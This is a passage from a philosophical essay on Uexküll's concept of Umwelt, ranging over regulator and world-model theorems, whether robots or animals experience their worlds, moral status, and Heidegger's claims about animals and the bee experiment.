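Now suppose that one of the best regulators used two settings in cold weather and that these led to different temperatures. Using one setting more often and the other less could make the more common of the two temperatures commoner still. That would lower the entropy, so the regulator wasn't one of the best after all. Every setting it uses in cold weather must therefore give the same temperature, and it can drop all but one without changing the result. Repeating this for each kind of weather leaves a rule that assigns one response to each event:

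h: S → R

Here S is the set of events in the system and R is the set of responses. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator follows a rule that assigns one response in R to each event in S, and they called the regulator a model of the system in this sense.

The title claims more than this. Suppose two settings are equally good in warm weather, and a heater picks between them at random. It regulates the room perfectly but doesn't follow a rule of this kind. Conant and Ashby acknowledged such regulators and called them "unnecessarily complex". *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the theorem requires only some good regulators to be models, and credits earlier blog posts by Baez and Wentworth with noticing this.

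I think the weak meaning of "model" is a more serious problem. The rule can assign the same response to every event, so in a building where the low setting suited all weather, a heater stuck on low would count as a model of the weather. The rule also requires no memory or prediction, only a suitable response to whatever is happening. It therefore doesn't follow that a successful and efficient brain must learn by forming models of its environment, as Conant and Ashby concluded. Their measure of success is also odd, since a heating system that kept the room at a constant 5 °C would have an entropy of 0 too.

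Their example of a cow better supports the idea that regulators anticipate. When ice-cold air blows past a cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin detect the cold and the body responds before the blood has cooled. Something in the cow must connect cold skin with the cooling that would follow, but this could be a fixed reflex, and the theorem doesn't show that it must be anything more.

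### Beliefs attributed by an observer

Researchers in artificial life have built many simple agents that perform tasks with no apparent internal model. Virgo and colleagues wanted a theorem that would also cover these agents. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as *being* a model if its behaviour corresponds to that of the system it regulates. Virgo and colleagues instead ask whether a regulator *has* a model, meaning that an observer can attribute beliefs to its internal states and that those beliefs change as a reasoner's would.

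The observer first chooses a good set G, containing the combinations of agent state x and environment state y that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set R of combinations within G that the whole system never leaves once it is there. The belief attributed to the agent in state x is then the set of environment states that R pairs with x:

belief(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

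For the agent that counts its steps, R pairs a count of 0 with cell 1, a count of 1 with cell 2, and so on, whether the lamp is on or off. When the count is 1, the observer attributes to the agent the belief "I am in cell 2, and the lamp may be on or off". A reasoner who believed this and stepped right would conclude "I am in cell 3, and the lamp may be on or off", which is the belief the observer attributes when the count is 2.

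Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can do this for every good regulator, at least when time moves in steps and nothing happens by chance. The system never leaves R, so a reasoner could always consistently hold the next belief. Because R lies within G, every state the agent believes possible also satisfies its goal.

The theorem applies even to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the observer has to attribute the same belief to it for as long as it works. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. An agent in cell 4 that always steps right resembles the doorstop, since its one permanent belief would be that it is in cell 4.

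This accounts for the simple agents, but it means that having a model, in this sense, doesn't distinguish a person from an inert object such as a doorstop. To distinguish them, we would need a measure of how trivial a model is, which Virgo and colleagues leave to future work. They also stress that the beliefs depend partly on the observer, who chooses what to count as the agent, its goal and the set R. The choice isn't arbitrary, because the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real. For example, the counter changes in step with the agent's position whether or not anyone describes this as a belief.

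### Models recovered from choices

Researchers use "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even a policy for choosing actions can count as implicitly containing one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens and colleagues, 2025) makes the idea precise for agents that can pursue many goals. It proves that if such an agent is sufficiently capable, anyone who can query its policy can extract a predictive model from it.

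The method offers the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose the corridor has no lamp, the agent can also step left, and a step right from cell 2 succeeds with probability p. The experimenter asks the agent either to press button A and then succeed in at most k of 50 attempts, or to press button B and then succeed in more than k. The button it presses shows which goal it treats as more achievable. If p is 0.7, about 35 attempts should succeed, so a competent agent will switch from B to A when k is near 35. Dividing the value of k at the switch by 50 gives an estimate of p.

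The estimate improves as the agent becomes more capable. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, gives the original bound as

error ≤ √(2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

n is the number of stages in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ is the largest fraction by which its chance of success may fall short of the best possible. Fifty attempts need 101 stages. With n = 101, p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most √(0.42 ÷ 90), or about 0.07.

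The original proof assumes that the agent observes the complete state of the world and never acts at random. In Ay and Löhr's terms, complete observation would put every state in a class of its own, which is far from any animal's situation. Cifuentes removes both assumptions, although the proof for agents that act at random requires δ below one half. He also shows that the agent needs to be good only at goals that offer two alternatives, a much smaller set.

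These theorems show that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct how its world works, but not that it has an internal model, meaning a structure whose states track the world and guide its actions. An agent that looked up the right choice for every possible goal in a huge table would pass the same test. No real agent could store such a table, because the number of possible goals grows too fast with their length. This is a good reason to expect something more compact inside a capable agent, but the theorems don't prove it.

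The theorems also give no reason to attribute a world model to a tick. Nobody can give a tick a choice between long sequences of arbitrary goals, and a few fixed responses may be enough for the goals it has. This is compatible with the view of James Gibson's followers in psychology that much skilled behaviour needs no inner representation.

Better evidence for an internal model would come from changing only the supposed model. Suppose an experimenter sets the corridor agent's counter back from 2 to 1 just as the agent arrives in cell 3. The agent should pass through cell 3 silently and sound the buzzer in cell 4, as if the corridor had shifted by one cell. Its Umwelt, as Ay and Löhr define it, would have the same four classes as before, because the corridor, the sensor and the available actions are unchanged.

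## Whether having an Umwelt requires experience

The agent in the corridor has an Umwelt with four classes by Ay and Löhr's definition, though few people would suppose that it experiences the corridor. Uexküll meant more by the word. In the meadow passage, he promised his readers the world "as it appears to the animals themselves", and added that such worlds unfold "not to the physical but only to the spiritual eye". A biologist who knew everything an animal can detect would still need a reason to think that anything appears to the animal.

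### From the functional cycle to experience

Uexküll never gave this reason as a formal argument, but its parts are spread through his books:

1. An animal responds to some things in its surroundings and not to others.
2. Its responses give those things a meaning.
3. Meaning requires a subject for whom things have it.
4. A subject experiences its world.

There is excellent evidence that animals respond selectively, but so does a vending machine, which accepts some coins and rejects others.

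Uexküll inferred meaning from response by relying on cases in which an animal's needs change what it does with an object, as when a hungry hermit crab starts to eat an anemone. Simple machines can do something similar. *Does a robot have an Umwelt?* (Emmeche, 2001) describes two mechanical tortoises, Elmer and Elsie, that the physiologist W. Grey Walter presented in 1950. Each had a photocell, a touch switch and two motors. A tortoise with charged batteries approached a distant light but turned away when the light became too bright. As its batteries ran down, the bright lamp in its kennel stopped repelling it, so it went in and recharged.

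For Elmer, the lamp changed from something to avoid into something to approach, much as the anemone changes from protection into food for the crab. If such a change in behaviour is enough to give an object a tone, the lamp had one for Elmer. If it isn't, the crab's behaviour doesn't show that the anemone has a tone either.

Whether meaning requires a subject depends on the kind of meaning. An engineer can explain how the lamp helps keep Elmer's batteries charged without assuming that Elmer is a subject. But some things are good or bad for an organism, regardless of their use to anyone else. A drought is bad for an oak even if nobody wants its timber. The oak is a subject in the sense that drought can harm it. Yet few people infer from this that the oak feels thirsty, and Uexküll did not attribute an Umwelt to plants.

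The last step therefore uses "subject" in a stronger sense than the one before it. Something can be good or bad for an organism without the organism experiencing it. People, for example, don't feel their pupils narrow in bright light, though this useful feedback loop reduces the light that reaches the retina. Emmeche thinks that an Umwelt is an experienced world, but he accepts that a living body contains a great deal of sign activity that never becomes part of that world.

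A defender of Uexküll could answer that the pupil's loop belongs to an organ, while experience belongs to the loops of the whole animal. This answer would need a rule for distinguishing the two kinds of loop, which is hard to find in Uexküll's theory because he described every living cell as an operator that perceives and acts. If perceiving always involves experience, then each of a tick's muscle cells has its own experiences.

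Uexküll was also ambivalent about the tick's experience. He declined to ask how butyric acid smells to it and noted only that the acid matters to it. But just before that, he had reasoned that no animal could endure eighteen years in which nothing changes, so a waiting tick must be in a state similar to sleep. The tick would have to endure the wait only if it could experience it. He seems to have assumed that ticks experience something, while admitting that he couldn't say what.

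### Lived worlds

The philosopher Evan Thompson is an enactivist, meaning he holds that an organism brings its world into being through its own activity. In *Mind in Life* (2007), which Feiten quotes, he calls an Umwelt an animal's "lived, phenomenal world", that is, the world as the animal experiences it.

Thompson starts from the fact that a living thing must take in matter and energy to replace what it loses, or die. Sugar as physics and chemistry describe it has no significance of its own, but it is food to a bacterium that needs it to survive. Thompson uses the term sense-making for this activity of giving things significance, and holds that it turns the organism's physical surroundings into an Umwelt.

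This supports the second and third steps better than Uexküll's crab does, because it explains why some responses are right for an organism and others wrong. It also distinguishes the organism from Elmer, whose batteries run down but whose wheels and wires don't depend on its activity to exist. The step to experience is harder, because the bacterium's need for sugar explains why sugar is good for it, but not why swimming towards sugar should feel like anything.

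Tønnessen (2015) holds in *Uexküllian phenomenology* that every organism has a first-person perspective. He treats consciousness as a special case of awareness, and finds awareness in forms "ranging from the amoeba to the (ludicrous?) human genius". An amoeba can therefore have a world without thinking about it. Tønnessen also does not have to say when in evolution a creature with experience was first born to parents without it.

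Tønnessen presents the universal first-person perspective as a basic premise and doesn't try to prove it. Nearly every biologist can agree that an amoeba is aware if this means only that it responds to its surroundings in ways that serve its life. But the claim that there is a way things feel to the amoeba needs evidence beyond its responses.

### Elevators

Daniel Dennett avoids the problem by leaving experience out of the definition. In a 2015 essay that Feiten quotes, he says that every organism has an Umwelt, the set of things that matter to it and that it needs to discriminate and anticipate. He calls this an "engineering" concept that as yet has nothing to do with consciousness and that applies just as well to a bank of elevators in a skyscraper.

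An elevator has to register which floor it is on, who has called it and whether something is blocking the door. If a passenger stands in the doorway, a sensor responds and the door reopens, then closes once the way is clear. This is a complete functional cycle that allows for failure and another try. Dennett supposes that the Umwelt of a starfish, a worm or a daisy is more like the elevator's than like the world as it appears to us.

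Much of the research on animal senses fits Dennett's definition. The experiments with finches, butterflies and mantis shrimps measured what the animals could tell apart and act on, and their results would be valid even if none of these animals had any experience. The definition also lets biologists study an animal's Umwelt without first settling whether the animal is conscious.

Feiten objects that organisms are living subjects and machines are not. Uexküll did believe this, and a reader who meets the word "Umwelt" only in Dennett's work will get a wrong idea of its history. But the objection assumes the point in dispute when it is used as an argument against Dennett.

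A stronger objection starts from Dennett's own phrase, that the things in an Umwelt "matter to" the organism. A blocked door matters to the passengers and the building's owner, but it is hard to see how it could matter to the elevator. Hunger leaves a starfish worse off whether or not anyone else cares. Dennett could drop the phrase and define an Umwelt only by what a system has to distinguish, but "has to" raises the same question, because the elevator's requirements come from its designers, while the starfish's come from what it needs to stay alive.

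So the elevator comparison leaves out a real difference between organisms and most machines. But that difference doesn't prove that a starfish has experiences, for the same reason that the oak's need for water doesn't prove that the oak has them.

### What it is like to be a bat

Thomas Nagel's essay *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) gave philosophers their usual way of stating what Dennett's definition omits. Nagel held that an organism has conscious experience if there is something it is like to be that organism, for the organism itself. Many bats find their way by calling and listening to the echoes. A person can imagine hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects by mouth, but this shows only what it would be like for a person to behave as a bat does. Nagel wanted to know what it is like for the bat, and he doubted that he could learn this from facts about its nervous system.

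Uexküll would have recognised the problem, which Emmeche restates in Uexküll's terms by writing that science gives us a model, within our own Umwelt, of the bat's Umwelt. But Nagel's essay can't complete the argument from functional cycles to experience, because he assumed that bats have experience. He chose them partly because they are mammals, related to us closely enough that few readers would object to the assumption. His argument concerns what we can know about an experience once we grant that it exists.

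Tønnessen (2001), in *Outline of an Uexküllian bio-ontology*, draws on Nagel to argue that there may be forms of life we can't imagine. He concludes that we shouldn't claim to know which features all living beings must have, and should speak only of life as we know it. His later premise that every living thing has a first-person perspective is consistent with this advice only if he limits it to life on Earth. Even then, the premise covers organisms whose experience, if they have any, we may be unable to imagine.

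The philosopher Kathleen Akins replied to Nagel in *What Is It Like to Be Boring and Myopic?* (1993). She argued that we can't tell in advance how much of a bat's point of view science will leave out, and examined the physiology of bat sonar in detail to see what it reveals. Sonar gives a simple example. Sound travels at about 343 metres a second in air and has to reach the target and come back, so

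distance = 343 × delay ÷ 2

An echo that arrives 10 milliseconds after the call comes from an object about 1.7 metres away. Moustached bats have neurons that respond best to particular delays, and hence to objects at particular distances. A physiologist can measure which distances these neurons cover, how finely they divide them, and how they respond as an insect gets closer. Bats can't detect the faint echoes from faraway objects, so their sonar has a shorter range than human vision.

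Such facts rule out many ideas about the bat's world. If its sonar can't detect a tree 100 metres away, the tree isn't part of any scene that sonar presents to the bat. Akins also questioned whether one can separate the feel of an experience from what it represents. If one can't, then learning what the bat's signals represent means learning something about its point of view.

Nagel could reply that a complete account of delays and neurons would still leave out what it is like to hear an insect at 1.7 metres. The reply has some force, but it is a prediction about what a complete account would contain, and nobody has one. Akins's method is more useful for studying Umwelten because it can show that a guess about an animal's world is wrong. But like Nagel's argument, it helps most with animals that we already have reason to think are conscious, since the same physiological questions apply to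 a robot with sonar.

### Robots with a perception world

Roboticists began to use Uexküll's vocabulary in the 1980s. Yazıcı (2018), in *The Relevance of Umwelt Theory in Embodied Artificial Intelligence Research*, names Rodney Brooks of MIT as one of the first. In 1986 Brooks used "Merkwelt", Uexküll's word for the world as an animal perceives it, to criticise researchers who gave their programs a simplified description of the world, in which people had already decided which objects there were and which of their features mattered.

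Brooks wrote in 1991 that each "robot species" would have its own Merkwelt, because its sensors differ from human senses. Where an engineer sees a chair, a robot with a ring of sonar sensors may receive only a few distance readings. Brooks therefore wanted robots to deal with the world directly through their own sensors and motors. According to Yazıcı, Brooks adopted the link between perception and action but did not try to apply Uexküll's whole theory. Brooks's advice is sound whether or not robots experience anything.

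Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory, collected empty drink cans. Its parts communicated very little with one another. The system that found a can turned the robot to face it but sent no message to the arm. The arm started to reach when sensors on the wheels showed that the robot had stopped moving. Each action produced the cue for the next, as when a tick's fall brings it into contact with hair.

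In 1997 the philosopher Andy Clark compared a robot with a tick and found the similarity between their "operational worlds" striking. He defined an Umwelt, in a passage Feiten quotes, as the features of the environment to which a type of animal is sensitised. In 2019 Clark wrote that one could properly assign an Umwelt to a simple robot, but that the robot "need not thereby experience any world at all".

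The robot Herbert is a problem for anyone who relies on the tick's three functional cycles as evidence of experience. Either such cycles are not enough for experience, or Herbert had it too. Uexküll would have looked for the difference in the tick's living cells, but then the cells are the evidence for experience and the functional cycles add nothing to it.

### Emmeche's argument that robots are only partly situated

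The designers of robots like Herbert call them "situated" because they respond to what is in front of them instead of working from an abstract description. Emmeche argues that these robots are only partly situated because they don't experience the situation. They may look where they are going, but unlike animals they can't see or feel what is there.

Emmeche considers the argument that Elmer has experience. If an Umwelt requires only a functional cycle, then Elmer has an Umwelt, and if an Umwelt is an experienced world, there is something it is like to be Elmer. Emmeche rejects the first premise because it would also give an Umwelt to an engine's governor, which reduces the fuel when the flywheel turns too fast. Critics can object that he has simply attributed a hidden capacity to organisms and denied it to machines. He concedes that this objection is partly fair, but denies that everything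 real about a subject must show in its behaviour.

Emmeche's positive reason for treating animals and robots differently comes from evolution. Each of us knows our own experience and can infer that other people probably have experience too, because they resemble us. Emmeche extends this reasoning to animals with a central nervous system, even ticks. A bird's brain does a similar job to ours and has the same evolutionary origin, while a robot's control system shares no such ancestry with us.

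Shared ancestry with humans gives some support to the idea that birds have experiences, but this support weakens as the relation becomes more distant. Structures with a common origin can also differ in function, as a bird's wing and a human arm do. The common ancestor of ticks and humans may have had a nervous system but no experience, which could have evolved later in our line and not in the tick's. Robots share no ancestry with us, which removes one reason to attribute experience to them but doesn't show that they lack it.

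Emmeche also suggests that experience helps organise an animal's movements, so that a system without it could never move with the full grace and independence of higher animals. He admits that this is unproven and perhaps impossible to verify. Robots have become much more agile since 2001. If their movements come to match those of higher animals, anyone who accepts his suggestion will have to give it up or credit the robots with experience.

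It also conflicts with a note in the same paper, where Emmeche argues that natural selection can't act on an animal's pain, because an animal that felt nothing but behaved identically would survive just as well. If such an animal is possible, graceful movement doesn't require experience. But if experience does improve an animal's movements, selection can favour experience because it helps the animal catch insects and escape predators.

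Another reply to Emmeche, Murdeshwar's essay for a 2022 lecture course on Uexküll at the University of Tartu, goes to the opposite extreme. It applies the work of Tessa Leach, who attributes experience to non-living objects as well. On Leach's account, a robot's response to its sensors is evidence of experience, and the robot Elmer also experiences being lifted by a hand that its sensors can't detect. A tick likewise experiences the rock that knocks it off its branch, even if its senses don't register it.

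Leach does not have to explain why only living matter would have experience. But if being affected by something counts as experiencing it, a tick also experiences the electric field that pulls it onto a cow. An Umwelt would then contain everything that affects an organism, so the concept would no longer distinguish what an animal perceives from what merely happens to it.

### Development and the living body

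Some roboticists thought that a robot might acquire a world of its own by developing as a child does. In *On the epigenesis of meaning in robots and organisms*, Ziemke (2002) discusses Cog and Infanoid, two robots with a head, arms, hands and a pair of cameras for eyes. Their builders wanted them to learn from human carers, as infants do. The cognitive scientist Jordan Zlatev argued that a robot with a suitable body, a place in a community and a human-like course of development could come to have meaning and consciousness.

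The semiotician Winfried Nöth objected that a machine's goals come from outside, from the engineer who designed it and the user who switches it on and off. Ziemke weakens this objection with the example of a robot child that learns the names of the family and the dog, then plays with the neighbours' children and comes home with words its owners never taught it. It would be odd to insist that these words have meaning only for the owners. A goal can also come from outside and still be one's own, as when sheepdogs want to herd even though people bred them to do it.

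Ziemke nevertheless doubts that such a robot would have a mind. One reason is John Searle's 1980 thought experiment, the Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows rules for answering Chinese messages. People outside find the answers meaningful, but the man understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program can't produce understanding, and he thought that putting the program in a robot would make no difference. Critics reply that the man is only one part of the system and needn't understand Chinese himself, just as a single neuron doesn't. This dispute is unresolved, so the Chinese room can't settle whether a robot has an Umwelt.

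Ziemke's other reason concerns the body. Cog's software could develop, but its hardware stayed as built, whereas an animal's body and nervous system develop together from a single cell. Signals from the animal's muscles and joints keep updating its brain's picture of the body. Thure von Uexküll and his colleagues thought this feedback gives us our sense of being at the centre of our world. Robots can have sensors in their joints too, but Ziemke considers their bodies and programs far less closely integrated.

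These differences are good evidence that a robot's Umwelt would be unlike a human's, but weaker evidence that a robot would have none, since a tick's Umwelt is also unlike ours. Ziemke's case against any robot Umwelt depends on the further claim that only systems that build and maintain themselves have meanings of their own. Biologists call such systems autopoietic.

Like Thompson's sense-making, this account explains how things can be good or bad for an organism, but neither explains experience. It also gives no reason to exclude machines permanently. Ziemke thinks that artificial systems that make and maintain themselves would be a more natural route to artificial minds than humanoid robots, though he expects the results to be very unlike people.

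The writers disagree about which things have an Umwelt as well as about whether an Umwelt involves experience:

| Writer | Single-celled organism | Tick | Robot such as Elmer or Herbert | Does an Umwelt involve experience? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dennett | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the model of the elevators | Not by definition |
| Tønnessen | Yes | Yes | Not covered by his claim about living things | Yes |
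| Emmeche | No | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Leach, as Murdeshwar presents her | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Dennett and Leach give the same answer about every item in the middle columns, but for opposite reasons. So if a writer attributes an Umwelt to a robot, we can't infer from that whether the writer thinks the robot can feel.

### What would follow for moral status

A being has moral status if we should take it into account for its own sake. On the selective reading, having an Umwelt doesn't give a being moral status, since even an elevator has an Umwelt and we don't wrong it by blocking its door. The concept can still help people treat animals better once they have another reason to care about them. For example, someone who wants to protect turtle hatchlings needs to know which lamps they respond to.

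On the constructive reading, every Umwelt is an experienced world, so anything that has one is at least a candidate for moral concern. This would include ticks and, on Tønnessen's view, amoebae. It would also include a robot, if a robot could have an Umwelt in this sense.

Tønnessen (2003), in *Umwelt ethics*, builds an ethics on Uexküll's theory and uses it to interpret the platform of deep ecology, a movement that values non-human life for its own sake. He regards the loss of biodiversity as the most important aspect of the ecological crisis. In his view, biodiversity is phenomenal as well as physical, so when a species dies out, a way of experiencing the world disappears with it. He therefore thinks the ecological crisis can be understood as an ontological crisis, a crisis in what exists.

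Philosophers who base moral status on the capacity to suffer, as Peter Singer does, would not accept that having an Umwelt is enough. Even if an amoeba has a first-person perspective, it may have no pleasant or unpleasant experiences, and then nothing we do to it can make its life feel worse. Tønnessen could answer that a perspective has value in itself, but that is a separate moral claim that does not follow from Uexküll's biology.

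The emphasis on biodiversity raises a different difficulty. If each individual has its own Umwelt, the death of the last 100 members of a rare beetle species ends 100 Umwelten, while draining a pond full of common water fleas may end many thousands. Counting individual Umwelten would make the pond the greater loss, but an ethics centred on biodiversity would normally give priority to the beetles. Defending that priority requires valuing kinds of Umwelt as well as individual ones, because other water fleas will still have a similar kind of Umwelt, while the beetles' kind will disappear with their species.

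Uexküll's own politics illustrates a risk of valuing something larger than the individual. He thought every animal is a subject with a world of its own, yet he also described the state as an organism. In the 1933 edition of his book on the state, Feiten reports, he called members of foreign races who harmed the state "parasites" and praised Hitler as its doctor. Tønnessen rejects this side of Uexküll's thought, and in his later paper he calls the individual "the primary stakeholder in nature". Defenders of an Umwelt ethics who take this seriously would have to explain what we owe to each water flea, not only to the species.

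## Whether humans are enclosed in an Umwelt

Uexküll thought that humans, including scientists, live in Umwelten just as other animals do. On this view, as Tønnessen puts it, the human Umwelt is one phenomenal world among many and the "actual perceptual horizon" of every researcher. Several German philosophers admired Uexküll's work on animals but disagreed with him about humans, holding that an animal has only an environment while a human being has a world.

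### The Umwelten of scientists

Uexküll ended his 1934 book with the Umwelten of researchers. The astronomer's contains little besides a telescope and the stars. The physicist, according to Shores's summary of *Theoretical Biology*, recognises a single real world of places, moments and movement, and reduces every other property of things to atoms changing place. "In the behaviorist's environment of Nature, the body produces the mind", Uexküll wrote, while in the psychologist's the mind produces the body. He thought these versions of nature, like the different oaks, can't be added together.

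Brentari (2015), in *Jakob von Uexküll*, objects that scientists want results that others can check. If every discipline has its own equally valid Umwelt, nobody can confirm or refute anyone else's results. Uexküll spent decades attacking mechanists for being wrong, so he can hardly have been satisfied with this conclusion.

The disciplines also overlap more than Uexküll's examples suggest. In 1868 astronomers found an unexplained line in the Sun's spectrum, which led to the proposal of a new element, helium. Chemists isolated helium on Earth in 1895 and recognised it by the same line.

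Astronomers and chemists have the same kinds of eyes and ears. They differ in training, instruments and interests, all of which they can change. Uexküll's examples of scientists therefore illustrate tone, since the same thing means something different to each scientist, but they don't show that each scientist has a separate perception world.

### Environment and world

The philosophers who separated humans from animals most sharply belonged to, or were close to, philosophical anthropology, a German movement that tried to define humans' place among living things. Max Scheler (1874–1928) reviewed Uexküll's essays favourably in 1914, valuing them as an argument against Darwinians who, in his view, mistook human surroundings for the world in which every species must struggle. He later wrote that everything an animal notices is "securely embedded in the frame and boundary of its environment".

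Scheler called human beings open to the world (*weltoffen*). Brentari, following the philosopher Guido Cusinato, explains this as an ability to postpone satisfaction. A mosquito notices only what serves its drives, whereas a hungry person who finds a mushroom can put off eating it and wonder what species it is. But Scheler didn't think people are always so detached. He also described an everyday human milieu, in which the sun differs from the sun as astronomers describe it.

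Arnold Gehlen (1904–1976) started from the human body. Other animals have organs and instincts that suit them to particular surroundings, he argued, while humans are unspecialised and have few instincts. They survive by creating a culture, whose institutions make their behaviour more reliable. Uexküll had compared the different ways people see a forest to the different ways animals see it. Gehlen rejected this comparison because the animals' behaviour depends on instincts tied to a natural environment, whereas people acquire their specialities within a culture.

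This is a good reply to Uexküll, because a forester's child can become a poet. But a lack of specialisation doesn't remove the limits of the senses, and no upbringing lets a child hear a bat's highest calls. Humans also aren't the only animals that prepare for more than one way of life. Brentari cites Konrad Lorenz's view that exploring animals investigate many things before they need them, and so learn which may be useful.

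Ernst Cassirer (1874–1945) knew Uexküll and often visited his institute in Hamburg. In *An Essay on Man* (1944), he added a third link to the functional cycle, placing a "symbolic system" that includes language, myth, art and religion between the human receptors and effectors. An animal responds to signals, which stand for things and prompt an action, whereas a symbol allows a person to think about something without responding to it. A shout of "fire" in a theatre is a signal to run, but someone who reads the word in a novel can think about fire without running.

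Cassirer thought that physical reality recedes as symbolic activity advances, until a person is "constantly conversing with himself". That sounds like another kind of enclosure, but one in which people can use symbols to describe the limits of their own senses, for example by saying that bees see ultraviolet light and humans can't.

### Heidegger's three theses

In March 1929, Martin Heidegger (1889–1976) heard Cassirer lecture on philosophical anthropology and refer often to Uexküll. The following winter he gave his own account of animals in a lecture course, translated as *The Fundamental Concepts of Metaphysics* (1995). He organised it around three theses: the stone is without world, the animal is poor in world, and man is world-forming.

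Heidegger provisionally defined a world as the things that a being has access to and can deal with. A stone on a path presses against the ground but has no access to it. A lizard basking on the stone has some relation to the stone. Heidegger argued that the stone can't even lack a world, because only a being that could have access to things can lack something.

Heidegger called animals "poor" because they can respond to things but, unlike humans, cannot take something as the thing it is. A bee knows the colour and scent of a blossom, but according to Heidegger it doesn't know the stamens *as* stamens. He therefore meant more than that animals have access to fewer things. He did not mean that they are inferior, and pointed out that a falcon sees better than a person and a dog smells better. He also considered an amoeba as complete an animal as an elephant.

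Heidegger called the animal's condition captivation (*Benommenheit*). In his view, things trigger the animal's drives and absorb it, but never appear to it as things. For example, some female insects eat the male after mating. He said that to the female, the male is first a sexual partner and then prey, but never simply another living creature. He called the range of possible triggers a "disinhibiting ring" that every animal carries with it for life.

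Uexküll described the hermit crab's anemone in much the same way, as protection at one moment and food at another. From such cases he concluded that things have tones for people too, while Heidegger concluded that if the animal can't take something as something, it is separated from man "by an abyss".

### The bee that goes on drinking

Heidegger's main evidence for captivation is an experiment on a bee. An experimenter put the bee in front of a bowl that held more honey than it could take in at once. The bee drank for a while, stopped and flew away. But when an experimenter carefully cut away a bee's abdomen as it drank, the bee kept drinking while the honey ran out behind it. This suggests that the first bee had not stopped because it noticed there was too much honey.

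Heidegger thought this "shows conclusively" that the bee doesn't recognise that there is too much honey. He added that it doesn't notice the loss of its abdomen either. In his view, an intact bee stops drinking because a feeling of fullness inhibits its drive to drink. This inhibition isn't related to the honey in the bowl, and it never occurs in a bee without an abdomen.

Heidegger gave no source for the experiment and didn't say how many bees took part. In *Aus dem Leben der Bienen*, Christoph Hoffmann (2014) traces Heidegger's animal examples in part to Karl von Frisch's popular 1927 book on bees, which has the same title.

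If the report is accurate, it supports only the conclusion that whether a bee stops drinking depends on its abdomen, and that the sight or taste of leftover honey isn't enough to stop it. Heidegger needed the much stronger conclusion that the bee doesn't apprehend the honey as something present at all, and that no animal ever apprehends anything as present.

The experiment doesn't support even the claim about honey. A bee could recognise honey and still depend on a signal from its abdomen to stop drinking. The bee's failure to notice the injury is also weak evidence, because the cut severs the nerves that would normally carry signals from the abdomen. A person whose mouth is numb after dental treatment can bite the inside of a cheek without noticing, and still recognise what they are eating.

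A better test would use intact bees. An experimenter could offer them two dishes, one with just enough honey to fill a bee and one with far more, and record which dish they return to. Bees would be equally full after feeding at either dish, so a preference for the dish with more honey would suggest that the leftover honey mattered to them.

The inference from bees to all animals is weaker still. Heidegger chose insects because the behaviour of higher animals seems so similar to our own. This may have helped him avoid reading human thoughts into animals, but it also left out the cases most likely to count against him.

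### Learning in Heidegger's own examples

Heidegger also described how bees find their way home. When beekeepers move a hive back a few metres, the bees first fly to the empty spot where it stood, then search until they find the hive. In one experiment, a bee was kept in a dark box at its feeding place for several hours. On release it flew in the wrong direction, and its error matched how far the sun had moved. Heidegger concluded that the bee is "given over" to the sun and flies at a fixed angle to it without regard to the hive.

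Biologists have since found that honeybees can allow for the sun's movement. Even the evidence in Heidegger's lectures suggests that bees are more flexible than captivation would imply. He reported that in familiar country, bees follow trees and houses instead of relying on the angle of the sun. He explained this as the drive to return home overriding the drive to fly in a certain direction. But bees can't inherit knowledge of particular trees and houses, so they must have learned these landmarks.

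Other animals are flexible in different ways. Uexküll's dog learned to treat boxes and footstools as seats, and the low-ranking chimpanzees in Brian Hare's experiments took account of what a rival had seen. Heidegger could reply that a bee may learn where its hive is without taking it *as* a hive, and that a chimpanzee may respond to what a rival has seen without grasping it as such.

This reply protects his thesis but weakens his argument for it. If captivation is compatible with anything an animal might learn or do, no experiment can count against it, but the bee that goes on drinking isn't evidence for it either.

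Heidegger himself raised another objection, that the animal may seem poor in world only by comparison with humans. Brentari thinks this is the basic fault of the account, which defines animals by what they lack and describes little of what is peculiar to them. *The Sheep of the Shepherd of Being* reads Heidegger more sympathetically, as wanting us to let the animal be what it is instead of treating it as something to use or investigate. That reading fits his refusal to rank animals but is hard to reconcile with his reliance on an experiment that cuts a bee in two.

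### How passive is the animal?

Brentari criticises this tradition for making the animal's Umwelt too passive. He says Scheler, Gehlen, Cassirer and Heidegger treat it as whatever passes through the filter of the animal's senses, and hold that only humans create a meaningful world. Uexküll's animals create meaning too, by producing their own signs and giving things a tone. Scheler and Heidegger had some excuse, because Uexküll's fullest descriptions of higher animals appeared in 1934, after Scheler had died and Heidegger had given his lectures.

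The charge fits Heidegger less well than the others. He wrote that the animal surrounds *itself* with its ring and that its life is a struggle to maintain that ring, so he saw the animal as active. He denied that the animal takes things as things, and showing that it is active doesn't refute this claim.

A stronger objection is that Heidegger looked for one essence of all animals, while Uexküll distinguished many levels of organisation, and "captivation" describes a jellyfish much better than a dog. At the lowest level, each contraction of a jellyfish stimulates the next, so in its Umwelt "the same bell always tolls". A sea urchin has many reflexes with no central direction. Uexküll contrasted it with higher animals by saying that a running dog moves its legs, whereas a sea urchin's legs move the sea urchin. A tick has a shared organ of perception, which might allow it to perceive smell,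 touch and warmth as a single prey animal.

Maurice Merleau-Ponty (1908–1961) saw more continuity between animals and people than Cassirer or Gehlen did. He thought the hermit crab brings an "architecture of symbols" to its surroundings and that this amounts to a "preculture" within nature. Cassirer had reserved symbols for humans, and Gehlen sharply distinguished an animal's changing use of an object from the variety of human culture.

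The crab is a poor example of culture, because there is no sign that it learned its uses of the anemone from other crabs. Songbirds are a better example, because some learn their songs from older birds. This shows that animals can pass on learned behaviour without human language, although it doesn't show that a bird can think about its song as one of several it might have learned.

### Human variety and the study of other Umwelten

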